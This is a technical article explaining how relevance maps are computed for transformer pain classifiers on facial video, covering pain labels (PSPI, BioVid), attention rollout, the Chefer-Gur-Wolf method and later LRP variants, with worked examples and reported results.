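# Relevance maps for transformer pain classifiers on facial video: how they are made, tested and read

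## Pain on video, its labels, and what a relevance map is

Automatic pain assessment uses software to estimate how much pain a person is in from signals such as facial video, heart rate or skin conductance. A video system takes a recording of the face and returns either a yes or no or a level of pain. Many recent systems are transformers, a type of neural network first built for translating text. Nobody can tell why such a network classed a clip as painful by inspecting its millions of parameters, so developers often publish a relevance map alongside the result. This is a heat map over the image that scores how much each region contributed to a chosen output of the model. *A Full Transformer-based Framework for Automatic Pain Estimation using Videos* (Gkikas and Tsiknakis, 2024), for example, describes transformers trained on video of volunteers undergoing painful heat, and includes maps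 whose bright areas tended to fall around the mouth and eyes. To judge whether such a map shows that the model recognises pain much as a nurse would, a reader needs to know what the developers trained the model to predict and what the colours measure.

### Why estimate pain from a face

Under the definition used by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), pain is unpleasant both as a sensation and as an emotion, and it either goes with real or possible tissue damage or feels as if it did. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) adds that pain is always personal and that clinicians should respect a person's report of it. The usual way to measure pain is therefore to ask the patient to give a number, pick a word or mark a point on a line. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses calls this the gold standard in a practice alert (AACN,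 2018), and *ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, July 2026) still described pain assessment as relying mostly on patients' own reports.

Some patients cannot report their own pain. Prajod, Huber and André, in *Using Explainable AI to Identify Differences Between Clinical and Experimental Pain Detection*, name infants, people with dementia and patients on ventilators. These patients may still feel pain, as the notes to the 2020 definition point out. Herr, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Pain Assessment in the Patient Unable to Self-Report*, write that no valid and reliable objective measure of pain exists. They recommend that nurses instead work through a hierarchy of evidence, which includes watching the patient's behaviour, including the face.

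The main argument for software is that it could monitor pain continuously. According to *Painful Data*, by Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, nurses in intensive care check pain about every four hours, and even that is hard to keep up outside intensive care. A camera could run between checks and follow pain as it rises and falls, which a single rating cannot do.

### Action units and the PSPI score

Psychologists developed the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression down into action units (AUs), numbered movements of the facial muscles. AU4 lowers the brow, AU6 raises the cheeks, AU7 tightens the eyelids, AU9 wrinkles the nose, AU10 raises the upper lip, AU12 pulls the lip corners obliquely, and AU43 closes the eyes. A certified coder grades each movement in the video from A (a trace) to E (the maximum), which count as 1 to 5, except for eye closure, which is marked only as absent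 or present.

Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon looked for the movements that carry most of the information about pain. In *The structure, reliability and validity of pain expression* (2008), 129 people with shoulder pain had their arms put through a series of movements, some painful and some not. Several facial actions told the two apart, but four of them seemed to act as a unit: lowering the brow, tightening the muscles around the eye, raising the upper lip and nose, and closing the eyes. The Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity (PSPI) adds them up:

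PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

The first three terms run from 0 to 5 and the last is 0 or 1, so the score runs from 0 to 16, though some papers put the top at 15. In one frame described by Lucey and colleagues, the coders marked AU6 at level C (3 points), AU9 at level B (2), and closed eyes (1), for a score of 6. In a frame from another patient, they marked AU4 at A (1), AU6 and AU7 both at D (4, because only the higher of the two counts), AU12 at D, and closed eyes (1), which also gives 6. AU12, a strong pull at the corners of the mouth in this frame, adds nothing because the formula has no term for it.

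A heat map can be compared with more than one list of "the pain regions" of the face. Chen, Ansari and Wilkie (2018), in *Automated Pain Detection from Facial Expressions using FACS*, describe a longer list of eleven units, which includes the lip corners, stretched or parted lips, a dropped jaw and a stretched mouth. They also note that pain shares units with disgust, sadness, fear and anger. Coding by hand takes about 100 minutes per minute of video, which is too slow for use on a ward but practical for labelling a dataset once to train software.

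### Two datasets and what their labels record

Much of the work on pain video uses one of two collections, and they define "pain" in quite different ways.

The UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive comes from the same group of 129 people. The part available to researchers covers 25 of them, in 200 video sequences with 48,398 frames. Each person stood and moved one arm, then the other, as far as it would go in several directions, so that the healthy shoulder served as a comparison for the painful one. Coders scored every frame, and each frame's label is its PSPI. About 83 percent of the frames (40,029) score 0, and fewer than 400 score 7 or more.

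For the BioVid Heat Pain Database, Werner, Al-Hamadi and colleagues strapped a heated plate to each volunteer's right arm (*Towards Pain Monitoring*, 2013). They first raised the temperature to find the point where that person felt the heat as pain and the point where the pain became unacceptable. These became the lowest and highest of four pain levels, with the other two spaced evenly between them. Each volunteer then received every level 20 times in random order, with the peak temperature held for four seconds and a pause of 8 to 12 seconds before the next. Part A, which most video studies use, holds 5.5-second clips from 87 healthy people. The University of Magdeburg's *The BioVid Heat Pain Database* lists 20 clips per person for each of the four levels and 20 more without pain, for a total of 8,700 clips. Each clip is labelled with the temperature level of the plate. Because the levels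 are set to each person's own range, the same level can mean different temperatures for different people.

The newer AI4Pain dataset, on which Gkikas and colleagues tested *ReFace*, has a similar design to BioVid, with electrical stimulation of the arm and hand. Its 65 participants set their own thresholds for low and high pain.

Neither label measures felt pain. A BioVid label records the stimulus. Werner and colleagues chose it because they wanted to recognise pain and not just its expression, and they present it as competing with self-report. This has some merit, since each volunteer's own judgement set the scale, but that happened only once, before the recording started. Each label therefore records the device's setting, not how that particular stimulus felt. It also may not correspond to anything on camera, because some volunteers showed no visible reaction even at their limit.

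A PSPI label has the opposite weakness, because it records what the face did, whatever the person felt. A frame in which someone has only closed their eyes scores 1, and Lucey and colleagues count 1 and above as pain when they compare frames. In the archive, patients marked their worst pain on a ten-centimetre line after each movement, and a trained observer later rated the same sequence from video. The two ratings correlate fairly well, at 0.74, but the observers rated 92 of the 200 sequences as showing no pain, while the patients rated only 35 at zero. So in at least 57 sequences, more than a quarter, a patient reported some pain and the observer saw none. Three of the sequences that Lucey and colleagues print as examples peak at a PSPI of 6, but the patients rated them 9, 6 and 6 out of 10, and the observer rated them 5, 4 and 2 out of 5.

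The choice of label also affects how a heat map is likely to look. To reproduce PSPI, a model has to pick up the brow, eyes, cheeks, nose and upper lip, or something that moves along with them, so bright patches there result partly from how the coders made the label. Head movement could be such a cue. The PSPI formula has no term for it, but Lucey and colleagues found that the variance of the head's left-right angle rose from about 37 to 56 in frames with a PSPI of 1 or more. With BioVid the range of usable cues is wider still, because anything visible that changes when the plate heats up will help a model predict the label.

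### How a vision transformer turns a frame into a score

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard transformer design for images. The network divides a frame of, for example, 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, which gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 768 numbers. The network multiplies this list by a learned matrix to produce a vector called a token, which represents the patch from then on. It then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position, because otherwise identical patches in different parts of the frame would have identical tokens. Finally, it puts a class token in front, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image, bringing the total to 197 tokens.

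Next, the tokens exchange information through a step called attention. From each token the network computes three shorter vectors, again with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all 197, and each comparison (a dot product) yields a number that is large when query and key match. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted sum of all the values, which is how *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines attention. In symbols:

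A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a query, used to scale the matches so that they stay in a workable range. If there were only three patches, and their scaled matches with the class token were 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two thirds of what the class token received would then come from the first patch's value.

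A transformer does this several times in parallel, with separate matrices each time. Each copy is called an attention head, and the network combines their outputs. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it, so part of the original patch always carries through. Attention and the feed-forward network together make up one layer. The smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

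After the last layer, the model uses only the class token. A final learned matrix converts it into one score per class, such as "pain" and "no pain", and the higher score is the model's answer. Any information from the face that affects the answer must therefore have reached the class token by then. A model can instead average all the patch tokens, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues found works about as well if the learning rate is adjusted. Such a model has no class token from which to start tracing relevance back.

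Gkikas and Tsiknakis's pain model cuts each patch again into squares of 4 by 4 pixels and feeds the results from all 138 frames of a clip into a second transformer, which classifies the whole clip. Their relevance maps cover the part of the model that handles single frames. *ReFace* departs further from the standard design by cutting the face into quarters and stacking them, together with the sampled frames, before it makes any tokens. Each token then contains a spot from all four quarters at several moments, so its score could not simply be mapped back onto one place on the face.

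### From attention to relevance

In A, the class token's row has one weight for each patch. Laid out on the 14 by 14 grid, these weights make a heat map, usually called an attention map. This map is a poor explanation of why the model decided on "pain". A 12-layer model with 12 heads produces 144 such maps for every frame. Each shows how much the class token drew on each patch's token in one head of one layer, but not what the values contained or whether later layers used them. From the second layer on, each token already holds a mixture of other patches. The weights are also the same whichever output one wants to explain, so the maps for "pain" and "no pain" would be identical.

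A relevance map starts from one chosen output, such as the score for "pain", and is meant to assign each patch its share in that output. The method of Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf (2021) combines the attention weights with information about how the chosen score depends on them. The map is still coarse, because a plain vision transformer with patches of this size gives only 196 numbers per frame. The colours look smooth because software stretches those numbers over the photograph.

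### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A relevance map is plausible to the extent that it agrees with what a human expert expects to see. People who look at a map of a face in pain nearly always judge its plausibility. The map seems right to them if the brow and eyes are bright, and wrong if the wall behind the patient is bright. Faithfulness is a separate property, which measures how well the map agrees with what changes the model's output. This form of the distinction comes from work on language, where *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two.

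A map can have either property without the other. If a model relies on the pillow under the patient's head, a faithful map will highlight the pillow, which looks implausible but reveals the problem. An unfaithful map of the same model might highlight the brow, which would look plausible and falsely reassure readers. Jacovi and Goldberg regard this combination, plausible but unfaithful, as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending and believes that it reflects how the model reached its prediction. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes the same point about medicine, where a convincing but unfaithful explanation can deceive its user about how a model works.

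An expert's approval therefore cannot establish that a map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people already knew how the model reached its outputs, they would not need the map. Researchers can instead test the map by erasing the regions with the highest relevance and checking whether the output changes. Even this test is indirect, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

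One of those assumptions, that each region contributes independently and so can have its own number, fits PSPI pain scores poorly. In the second worked case above, cheek raising and eyelid tightening both stood at 4, and the formula took the higher. Removing either one leaves the score at 6, but removing both lowers it to 2. If a model had learned the formula perfectly, it would be hard to say what the right relevance for the cheek was. Hiding only the cheek would not change the model's score, and neither would hiding only the eyelids, so either test would suggest that the hidden region did not matter. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, so they would not call heat maps worthless because of such a case. They ask for degrees of faithfulness, measured for a particular model, task and kind of input.

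### Three questions between a map and a decision

Suppose a relevance map for one clip highlights the eyes, and a clinician is inclined to trust the model's "pain" prediction because of it. Whether that trust is justified depends on the answers to three separate questions.

A relevance map is faithful if it shows what the model used. One can study faithfulness without knowing anything about pain, using only the model, the images and a way of changing them.

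Even a perfectly faithful relevance map cannot show whether what the model used is a sign of pain. The map may point to closed eyes, which may be a response to pain, to a bright lamp or to boredom during a long experiment. Closed eyes may also be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of pain. Deciding between these explanations requires knowledge of how people express pain, and recordings from other people in other places.

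A map that helps a clinician judge whether the model's output is right isn't necessarily faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment about an explanation system for text that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without, because they would trust the sensible-looking ones, even though no highlight had anything to do with how the model worked. A pain map that highlighted the eyes in correct cases and the background in incorrect ones would help a nurse in the same way. Conversely, a faithful map may leave the nurse no better at spotting the model's mistakes, or make the nurse more confident in them.

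## How to compute a relevance map with the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf

The method has two versions, both presented at computer vision conferences in 2021. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) describes the longer one, presented at CVPR. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), presented later that year at ICCV, simplifies it. The ICCV version needs only a model's attention weights and their gradients, and it does about as well on a plain vision transformer, so anyone making a map today would probably start with it. But its formula is hard to follow without the CVPR version, which builds on an older method called rollout.

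### What rollout adds to attention maps, and what it leaves out

Rollout combines the attention maps of all layers to trace the mixed tokens of later layers back to the original patches. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) treat each attention weight as the proportion of one token's information that comes from another. Suppose 0.4 of the class token's information comes from the mouth token in the last layer, and 0.5 of the mouth token's information came from the patient's collar one layer earlier. Then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the class token's information came from the collar through the mouth token. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices adds up all such paths to give the collar's total.

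The calculation also has to allow for skip connections, through which each token keeps part of itself from one layer to the next. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by mixing the attention matrix with the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout multiplies together the matrices ½I + ½W from all layers, where I is the identity matrix and W is the layer's attention averaged over its heads. The class token's row of the product is the heat map. Chefer, Gur and Wolf use I + W instead, which multiplies every value by the same constant and leaves the picture unchanged.

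In the main test, a small transformer predicted from the beginning of a sentence whether the verb would be singular or plural. Abnar and Zuidema blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The average rank correlation with those changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. The advantage nearly disappeared with a sentiment classifier, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for attention and 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution because rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats rollout as describing how tokens exchange information through attention, not how they actually develop inside the network.

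Like a single attention map, rollout ignores the values and comes out the same for "pain" and "no pain". It also leaves out the feed-forward networks. Because attention weights are never negative, the map doesn't show whether a patch raised or lowered the pain score. Chefer and colleagues found that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens, and they note that contributions that should cancel out can add up instead.

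*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout because it closely follows how a transformer routes information between patches. Rollout is still useful for studying that routing, but it can't explain why the model chose "pain" over "no pain".

### Passing relevance back from the chosen class

The CVPR method starts at the output so that the map depends on the class. The user picks a class, which need not be the one the model predicted, and gives it a relevance of 1 and every other class 0. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique from 2015, then passes the relevance backwards through the network. LRP's main principle is conservation. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the contributions in each layer add up to the score being explained, so a layer can only redistribute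 the relevance it receives from the layer above.

In a layer that computes weighted sums, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and an output of 2, the sum of 3 from one input and −1 from another. In strict proportion, the inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1.

The CVPR method departs from strict proportion. The usual LRP rule relies on units that never produce negative outputs, but transformers use units that do, so Chefer, Gur and Wolf count only the contributions that are zero or positive. In the example, the first input gets all the relevance and the second gets none. The backward pass therefore drops some of the evidence against a class before the later step that explicitly removes negative values.

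*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already applied LRP to transformers, to find which attention heads mattered most. This only required propagating relevance back as far as the heads, so the study produced no scores for the input.

### Why the method normalises

A skip connection adds a layer's input, u, to its output, v. The proportional rule conserves relevance when dividing it between u and v, but it can produce very large values of opposite sign when u and v nearly cancel. If u is 100 and v is −99, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99. The total is still 1, but values this large can soon outweigh all the others in the calculation.

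In matrix products, the proportional rule doubles the total relevance. In the attention step, for example, the network multiplies the weights A by the values V, which both depend on the image, and the rule assigns the full relevance to each.

Chefer and colleagues solve both problems with one rescaling. They add up the relevance of each of the two inputs, ignore the signs of the two sums, and divide the incoming relevance in that ratio:

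share of u = |ΣRᵘ| / (|ΣRᵘ| + |ΣRᵛ|)

In the skip connection above, u gets 100/199 and v gets 99/199, or about 0.503 and 0.497. In the matrix product the two sums are equal, so each factor gets half. The rescaling stops the explosion by keeping each input's total between zero and the incoming relevance, but it also changes the sign of v's total, from −99 to about 0.497.

### From relevance to a heat map

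The backward pass gives a relevance to every attention weight, in every head of every block (block is another name for a transformer layer). Two formulas, numbered here as in the CVPR paper, turn these into a map:

Ā⁽ᵇ⁾ = I + Eₕ[(∇A⁽ᵇ⁾ ⊙ R⁽ᵇ⁾)⁺]  (13)

C = Ā⁽¹⁾ · Ā⁽²⁾ · … · Ā⁽ᴮ⁾  (14)

R⁽ᵇ⁾ holds the relevance of the attention weights in block b. ∇A⁽ᵇ⁾ holds their gradients, which measure how fast the class score would rise if one weight grew slightly and nothing else changed. The sign ⊙ multiplies each relevance by the gradient in the same position.

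The gradient makes the map specific to a class, which LRP alone hardly does. In the CVPR tests, standard LRP scored almost the same whether it started from the predicted class or the true one.

The raised plus sign sets every negative product to zero, and Eₕ then averages over the heads. If the heads were averaged first, a patch with +0.4 in one head and −0.4 in another would get 0 instead of 0.2. Removing negatives also prevents two negative entries on one path from multiplying to a positive one in equation 14.

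Adding I accounts for the skip connection, as in rollout, and equation 14 multiplies the blocks' matrices together. Block 1 is the one nearest the output, whereas most software numbers blocks from the input. Its matrix must come first in the product, on the left, because each row of a matrix belongs to the token that receives information.

For a vision transformer with 196 patches, C has 197 rows and 197 columns. The user takes the class token's row, drops that token's own entry and arranges the other 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid. The user then enlarges the grid to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values.

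These numbers no longer add up to the pain score. Conservation held during the backward pass, but using gradients, removing negative values and multiplying across blocks all break it. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as an approximation of the mean squared relevance, which differs from the original definition of relevance in LRP. A value of 0.2 therefore means only that a patch ranks above one with 0.1, not that it accounts for 20 percent of the pain score.

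### The simpler version

The ICCV version skips the backward pass of relevance and uses the attention weights themselves:

Ā = Eₕ[(∇A ⊙ A)⁺]

R ← R + Ā · R

R starts as the identity matrix, and the second line updates it once per block, from the input to the output. Since R + Ā · R equals (I + Ā) · R, the update for a plain vision transformer gives equations 13 and 14 with attention in place of propagated relevance.

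An attention weight times its gradient is a linear estimate of how much the score would fall if that weight dropped to zero. The gradient depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies, so the values also affect the map.

Chefer and colleagues point out that LRP needs a special implementation of every layer, while the simpler version without LRP needs only a few hooks, short pieces of code that save the attention weights and their gradients as the model runs. The simpler version performed almost as well on a standard vision transformer, and Chefer, Gur and Wolf concluded that LRP was unnecessary even for models of that kind. Numerical instability is another reason to be wary of the version with LRP. Achtibat and colleagues ran into it and left that version's LRP rules out of their comparison.

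### A worked example with three tokens

This example uses a model with two heads and three tokens: the class token, a patch showing the mouth and a patch showing the collar. In the last block, the class token's attention to the three is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) in head 1 and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) in head 2. The gradients of the pain score with respect to these attention weights are (0.1, 0.8, −0.4) in head 1 and (0, 0.1, −0.5) in head 2.

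The attention averaged over the heads is 0.35 for the mouth and 0.45 for the collar, so an attention map would show the collar as brighter. The simpler version of the Chefer method gives a different result.

| Token | Head 1: attention × gradient | Head 2: attention × gradient | Mean with signs kept | Mean after dropping negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
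| Mouth | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Collar | 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12 | 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30 | −0.21 | 0 |

The mouth has a relevance of 0.21 and the collar has 0. This improves on the attention map, since the collar did not raise the pain score. But the column with signs shows that the collar counted against pain exactly as much as the mouth counted for it, and the map doesn't show this. A patch of blank wall with no effect on the score would also get 0.

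Now suppose the model has an earlier block in which the mouth token attends to the collar. The weighted entry for that link is 0.5, and all other entries in the block are zero. After this block, the mouth's row in R is (0, 1, 0.5), with 1 for the mouth itself and 0.5 for the collar. The last block multiplies this row by 0.21, the class token's entry for the mouth, which gives the collar 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.105.

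The collar now appears on the map, half as bright as the mouth, as something that supported the "pain" result. The path through the mouth did support it, but the direct link had a value of −0.21. Adding the two with their signs gives the collar −0.105, so the map shows the right size with the wrong sign. Real models have many more paths, and a sum like this is itself only a rough estimate, so we can't tell from this example how often such reversals happen. The example does show that a bright patch did not necessarily raise the score overall.

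### Finding the evidence against pain

Achtibat and colleagues make the general objection that the gradient-weighted version can assign only positive relevance and leaves out counteracting evidence. This could matter a good deal for pain. If a relaxed brow lowered the pain score in a clip that the model still classed as painful, the map for "pain" might leave the brow as dark as the background.

A partial remedy is to make a second map for "no pain". If the gradients of the "no pain" score were exactly the negatives of those above, the last block would give the collar 0.21 and the mouth 0. Chefer and colleagues similarly made two maps for film reviews, one for the positive class and one for the negative. The software had split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and each half supported a different class. For a model with a single output, such as a PSPI estimate, reversing the sign of the output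 gives the second map.

The scores for "pain" and "no pain" are separate outputs, and their gradients need not be opposites. A patch can therefore be bright in both maps, so the two maps together don't show the balance of evidence between the classes.

The map also depends on whether the gradients come from the raw class score or from the probability that a final softmax computes from it. The derivative of softmax shrinks towards zero as one class's probability approaches 1, which is a reason to use the raw score. In Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method, smaller gradients dim the map and also change the relative brightness of its regions, because equation 14 multiplies blocks together. Halving every gradient in the example would halve the mouth's relevance to 0.105 but quarter the collar's to about 0.026, since the collar's path runs through two blocks. The collar would then be a quarter as bright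 as the mouth instead of half as bright. Maps made from probabilities may therefore differ between clips the model classifies with high and low confidence, for reasons unrelated to the face.

A paper should report choices like these next to the map it publishes. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method makes assumptions and that a heat map can be interpreted only in light of them. They propose that studies report these assumptions, including the conservation rule if the method has one. Someone using the Chefer method would also need to state the class, the version and the kind of output.

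### Models with cross-attention

The simplification was also meant to cover cross-attention, for which the CVPR version has no rule. In self-attention all tokens come from the same input, while in cross-attention tokens of one kind attend to tokens of another, as when the words of a question attend to the patches of a photograph.

The ICCV version keeps four relevance matrices for two kinds of input. The two that link each kind to itself start as identity matrices. The two that link one kind to the other start as zeros, because before any cross-attention neither contains anything of the other. When tokens of kind s draw on tokens of kind q, the main update is:

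Rˢᵠ ← Rˢᵠ + (R̄ˢˢ)ᵀ · Ā · R̄ᵠᵠ

The two outer matrices account for the mixing that has already happened within each kind of token. The bar over them marks a rescaling that subtracts the identity, divides each row by its sum, and adds the identity back. Without this, the mixing would count for too little, because the gradients usually make its entries small compared with the 1s on the diagonal. A further update adds to Rˢˢ the contribution from s that returns through q. For a classifier, the user then reads the class token's row in whichever matrix links that token to the image patches.

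The simpler method clearly outperformed its predecessor on an object detector with cross-attention. Chefer and colleagues ran the detector on 5,000 photographs and used the relevance maps as outlines of the detected objects. Average precision was 13.1 for the simpler method, 7.2 for an adapted version of the earlier CVPR method and 0.1 for rollout. The figures are low, even though the test accepted a looser overlap than usual, partly because the detector had never learned to draw outlines.

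### The original tests

In the CVPR paper's main tests, Chefer and colleagues used a standard vision transformer and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For the perturbation tests, they masked 10 to 90 percent of each picture's pixels and tracked the model's accuracy over 50,000 pictures. Positive perturbation masks the most relevant pixels first, so a good map should make accuracy fall quickly and leave a small area under the accuracy curve. Negative perturbation masks the least relevant pixels first, so a large area is better. A separate test compared the maps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 pictures. Its measure, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area the map and the object share, divided by the area they cover together.

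| Method | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | Segmentation mIoU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| CVPR version | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| CVPR version, attention in place of its gradient | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| CVPR version, last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
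| CVPR version, one block near the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |
| ICCV version | 17.32 | 54.61 | not tested |

All the perturbation figures here are for the predicted class. For the true class, the CVPR version did slightly better (16.04 and 55.04), which fits the claim that it is class-specific.

The method beat rollout by about three points in positive perturbation and one in negative perturbation, and by six and a half points in segmentation. The segmentation test compares the map with what people consider to be the object, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. A model may recognise a dog from its head alone, and a faithful map would then leave most of the dog dark. Chefer, Gur and Wolf said they aimed to do well on the field's accepted benchmarks without settling what an explanation should be.

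The ablation rows, which show results with parts of the method removed, suggest that most of the gain comes from combining relevance with gradients. The last block alone does nearly as well as all the blocks, so the product across blocks adds only a little. Still, the full method leads in negative perturbation, and removing either the gradient or the product puts it just below plain rollout.

These results are now mainly of historical interest for anyone working on pain. The tests covered photographs of objects, film reviews and questions about pictures, but not video or models trained to analyze faces. An ImageNet model also sorts images into 1,000 classes, most of which look very different from each other, while "pain" and "no pain" may differ only by a slight tightening around the eyes.

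### Which steps later rules change

Most later work has been on the backward pass. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues, including Wolf, found two places where a transformer fails to conserve relevance under a simple gradient rule: the attention heads and layer normalisation, which brings the numbers in the network to a standard spread. The share of relevance that passes through layer normalisation is 1 − Var/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the numbers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

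To fix this, they treat the divisor in layer normalisation and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Layer normalisation and attention then become weighted sums, for which the proportional rule works. In code, this takes little more than a few commands that stop gradients from flowing through the divisor and the weights.

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, changes the rule for the softmax inside attention, where the CVPR version passes relevance through unchanged. For an input xᵢ to the softmax, with output sᵢ and incoming relevance Rᵢ, AttnLRP computes xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ ΣRⱼ). Some relevance goes to a constant term that belongs to no input, because a softmax over N zero inputs still returns 1/N for each, so part of the output doesn't come from the inputs. At matrix products, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor, which in theory matches the CVPR normalisation.

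The larger difference is that AttnLRP traces relevance all the way to the input, so it doesn't need attention gradients, the removal of negatives or the product across blocks. A collar that counted against pain can therefore have negative relevance in the map. The maps are noisy in vision transformers, and Achtibat and colleagues reduce the noise with a parameter, γ, that damps contributions opposing a unit's output. They say γ needs tuning for each model and dataset, so the strength of negative evidence in the map depends partly on the value chosen.

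In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) object to the softmax rule because it retained only 0.29 of the relevance in their tests, compared with 0.82 when they held the attention weights fixed, as Ali and colleagues do. They consider a map that loses so much relevance a heuristic with enhanced contrast rather than a breakdown of the score. Achtibat and colleagues would presumably reply that the missing relevance never belonged to any patch, and that forcing it onto the patches made earlier versions unstable.

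Treating the attention weights as fixed also has a drawback, because relevance then flows only through the values and none reaches the queries and keys. The map can show what the mouth patch contributed once the model attended to it, but not why the model attended to it. For standard vision transformers, the choice of rule may matter little in practice, since Achtibat and colleagues measured almost the same faithfulness with both.

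HiLRP's main purpose is to extend relevance maps to other architectures. Equation 14 assumes that every block has the same tokens, but many newer models, such as the Swin transformer, merge neighbouring patches between some blocks. This changes the number of tokens, so the sizes of the matrices no longer match. Swin also restricts attention to small windows of the image. Developers can't directly apply either Chefer version to a pain model with such a design.

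Nishankar and colleagues sort the operations in these models into four types, each with its own rule:

- Weighted sums share relevance in proportion to contributions. Merging four patches into one counts as a weighted sum, so the merged token's relevance returns mainly to the patches that contributed most.
- Products of two quantities that both depend on the image hold one of them fixed.
- Normalisation steps hold the divisor fixed.
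- Rearrangements, such as cutting the image into windows, move relevance along with the tokens.

They also tried AttnLRP on five models of this kind without adding rules for merging. Relevance summed to zero in four of them and to about three times the score in the fifth. The brightest point of the map still fell on the object in at least 80 percent of pictures for every model, so looking at the maps would not have revealed the failure. HiLRP's own maps came closer to the full score, but summed to only 0.13 to 0.77 of it.

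According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier LRP methods for transformers also ignore the position vectors, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance due to position.

LXT, a software library by Achtibat and colleagues, implements AttnLRP, and HiLRP runs on top of LXT. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which works on the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients. Its rules apply to basic operations instead of whole layers, which is meant to avoid the need for new code for each new architecture.

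## How maps have been made for pain videos, and what the studies reported

Gkikas and Tsiknakis made their relevance maps with the CVPR version of the Chefer method. The maps cover only the frame encoder, the part of their pain model that processes single frames. A temporal module then combines the frames into a score for the whole clip, so how much the maps explain depends on how that module uses the information from each frame.

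### From a clip to a pain score

Software first finds the face in every frame and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth fall in roughly the same place. Gkikas and Tsiknakis aligned faces using three-dimensional landmarks, because people in severe pain often move their heads more, which causes errors in two-dimensional alignment.

The frame encoder, a Transformer in Transformer model, turns each frame into 192 numbers. Gkikas and Tsiknakis first trained it on VGGFace2, a face-recognition dataset with more than three million photographs of over nine thousand people. It therefore began training on pain already tuned to the features that distinguish one person's face from another's.

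The model joins the outputs for a clip's 138 frames into one list of 138 × 192 = 26,496 numbers. The temporal module first applies cross-attention, in which a small set of learned queries, the same for every clip, draws information from this list. It then applies two self-attention steps and produces the class scores.

Gkikas and Tsiknakis trained on 86 volunteers and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each of the 87. Four of their five tasks compared clips without pain with clips at one pain level, and the fifth covered all five levels, including no pain. The last column below is calculated from the accuracies and the number of clips (3,480 in each two-class task and 8,700 in the five-class task).

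| Task | Accuracy | Chance | Clips misclassified (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain or mild pain | 65.95% | 50% | 1,180 |
| No pain or moderate pain | 66.87% | 50% | 1,150 |
| No pain or severe pain | 69.22% | 50% | 1,070 |
| No pain or very severe pain | 73.28% | 50% | 930 |
| All five levels | 31.52% | 20% | 5,960 |

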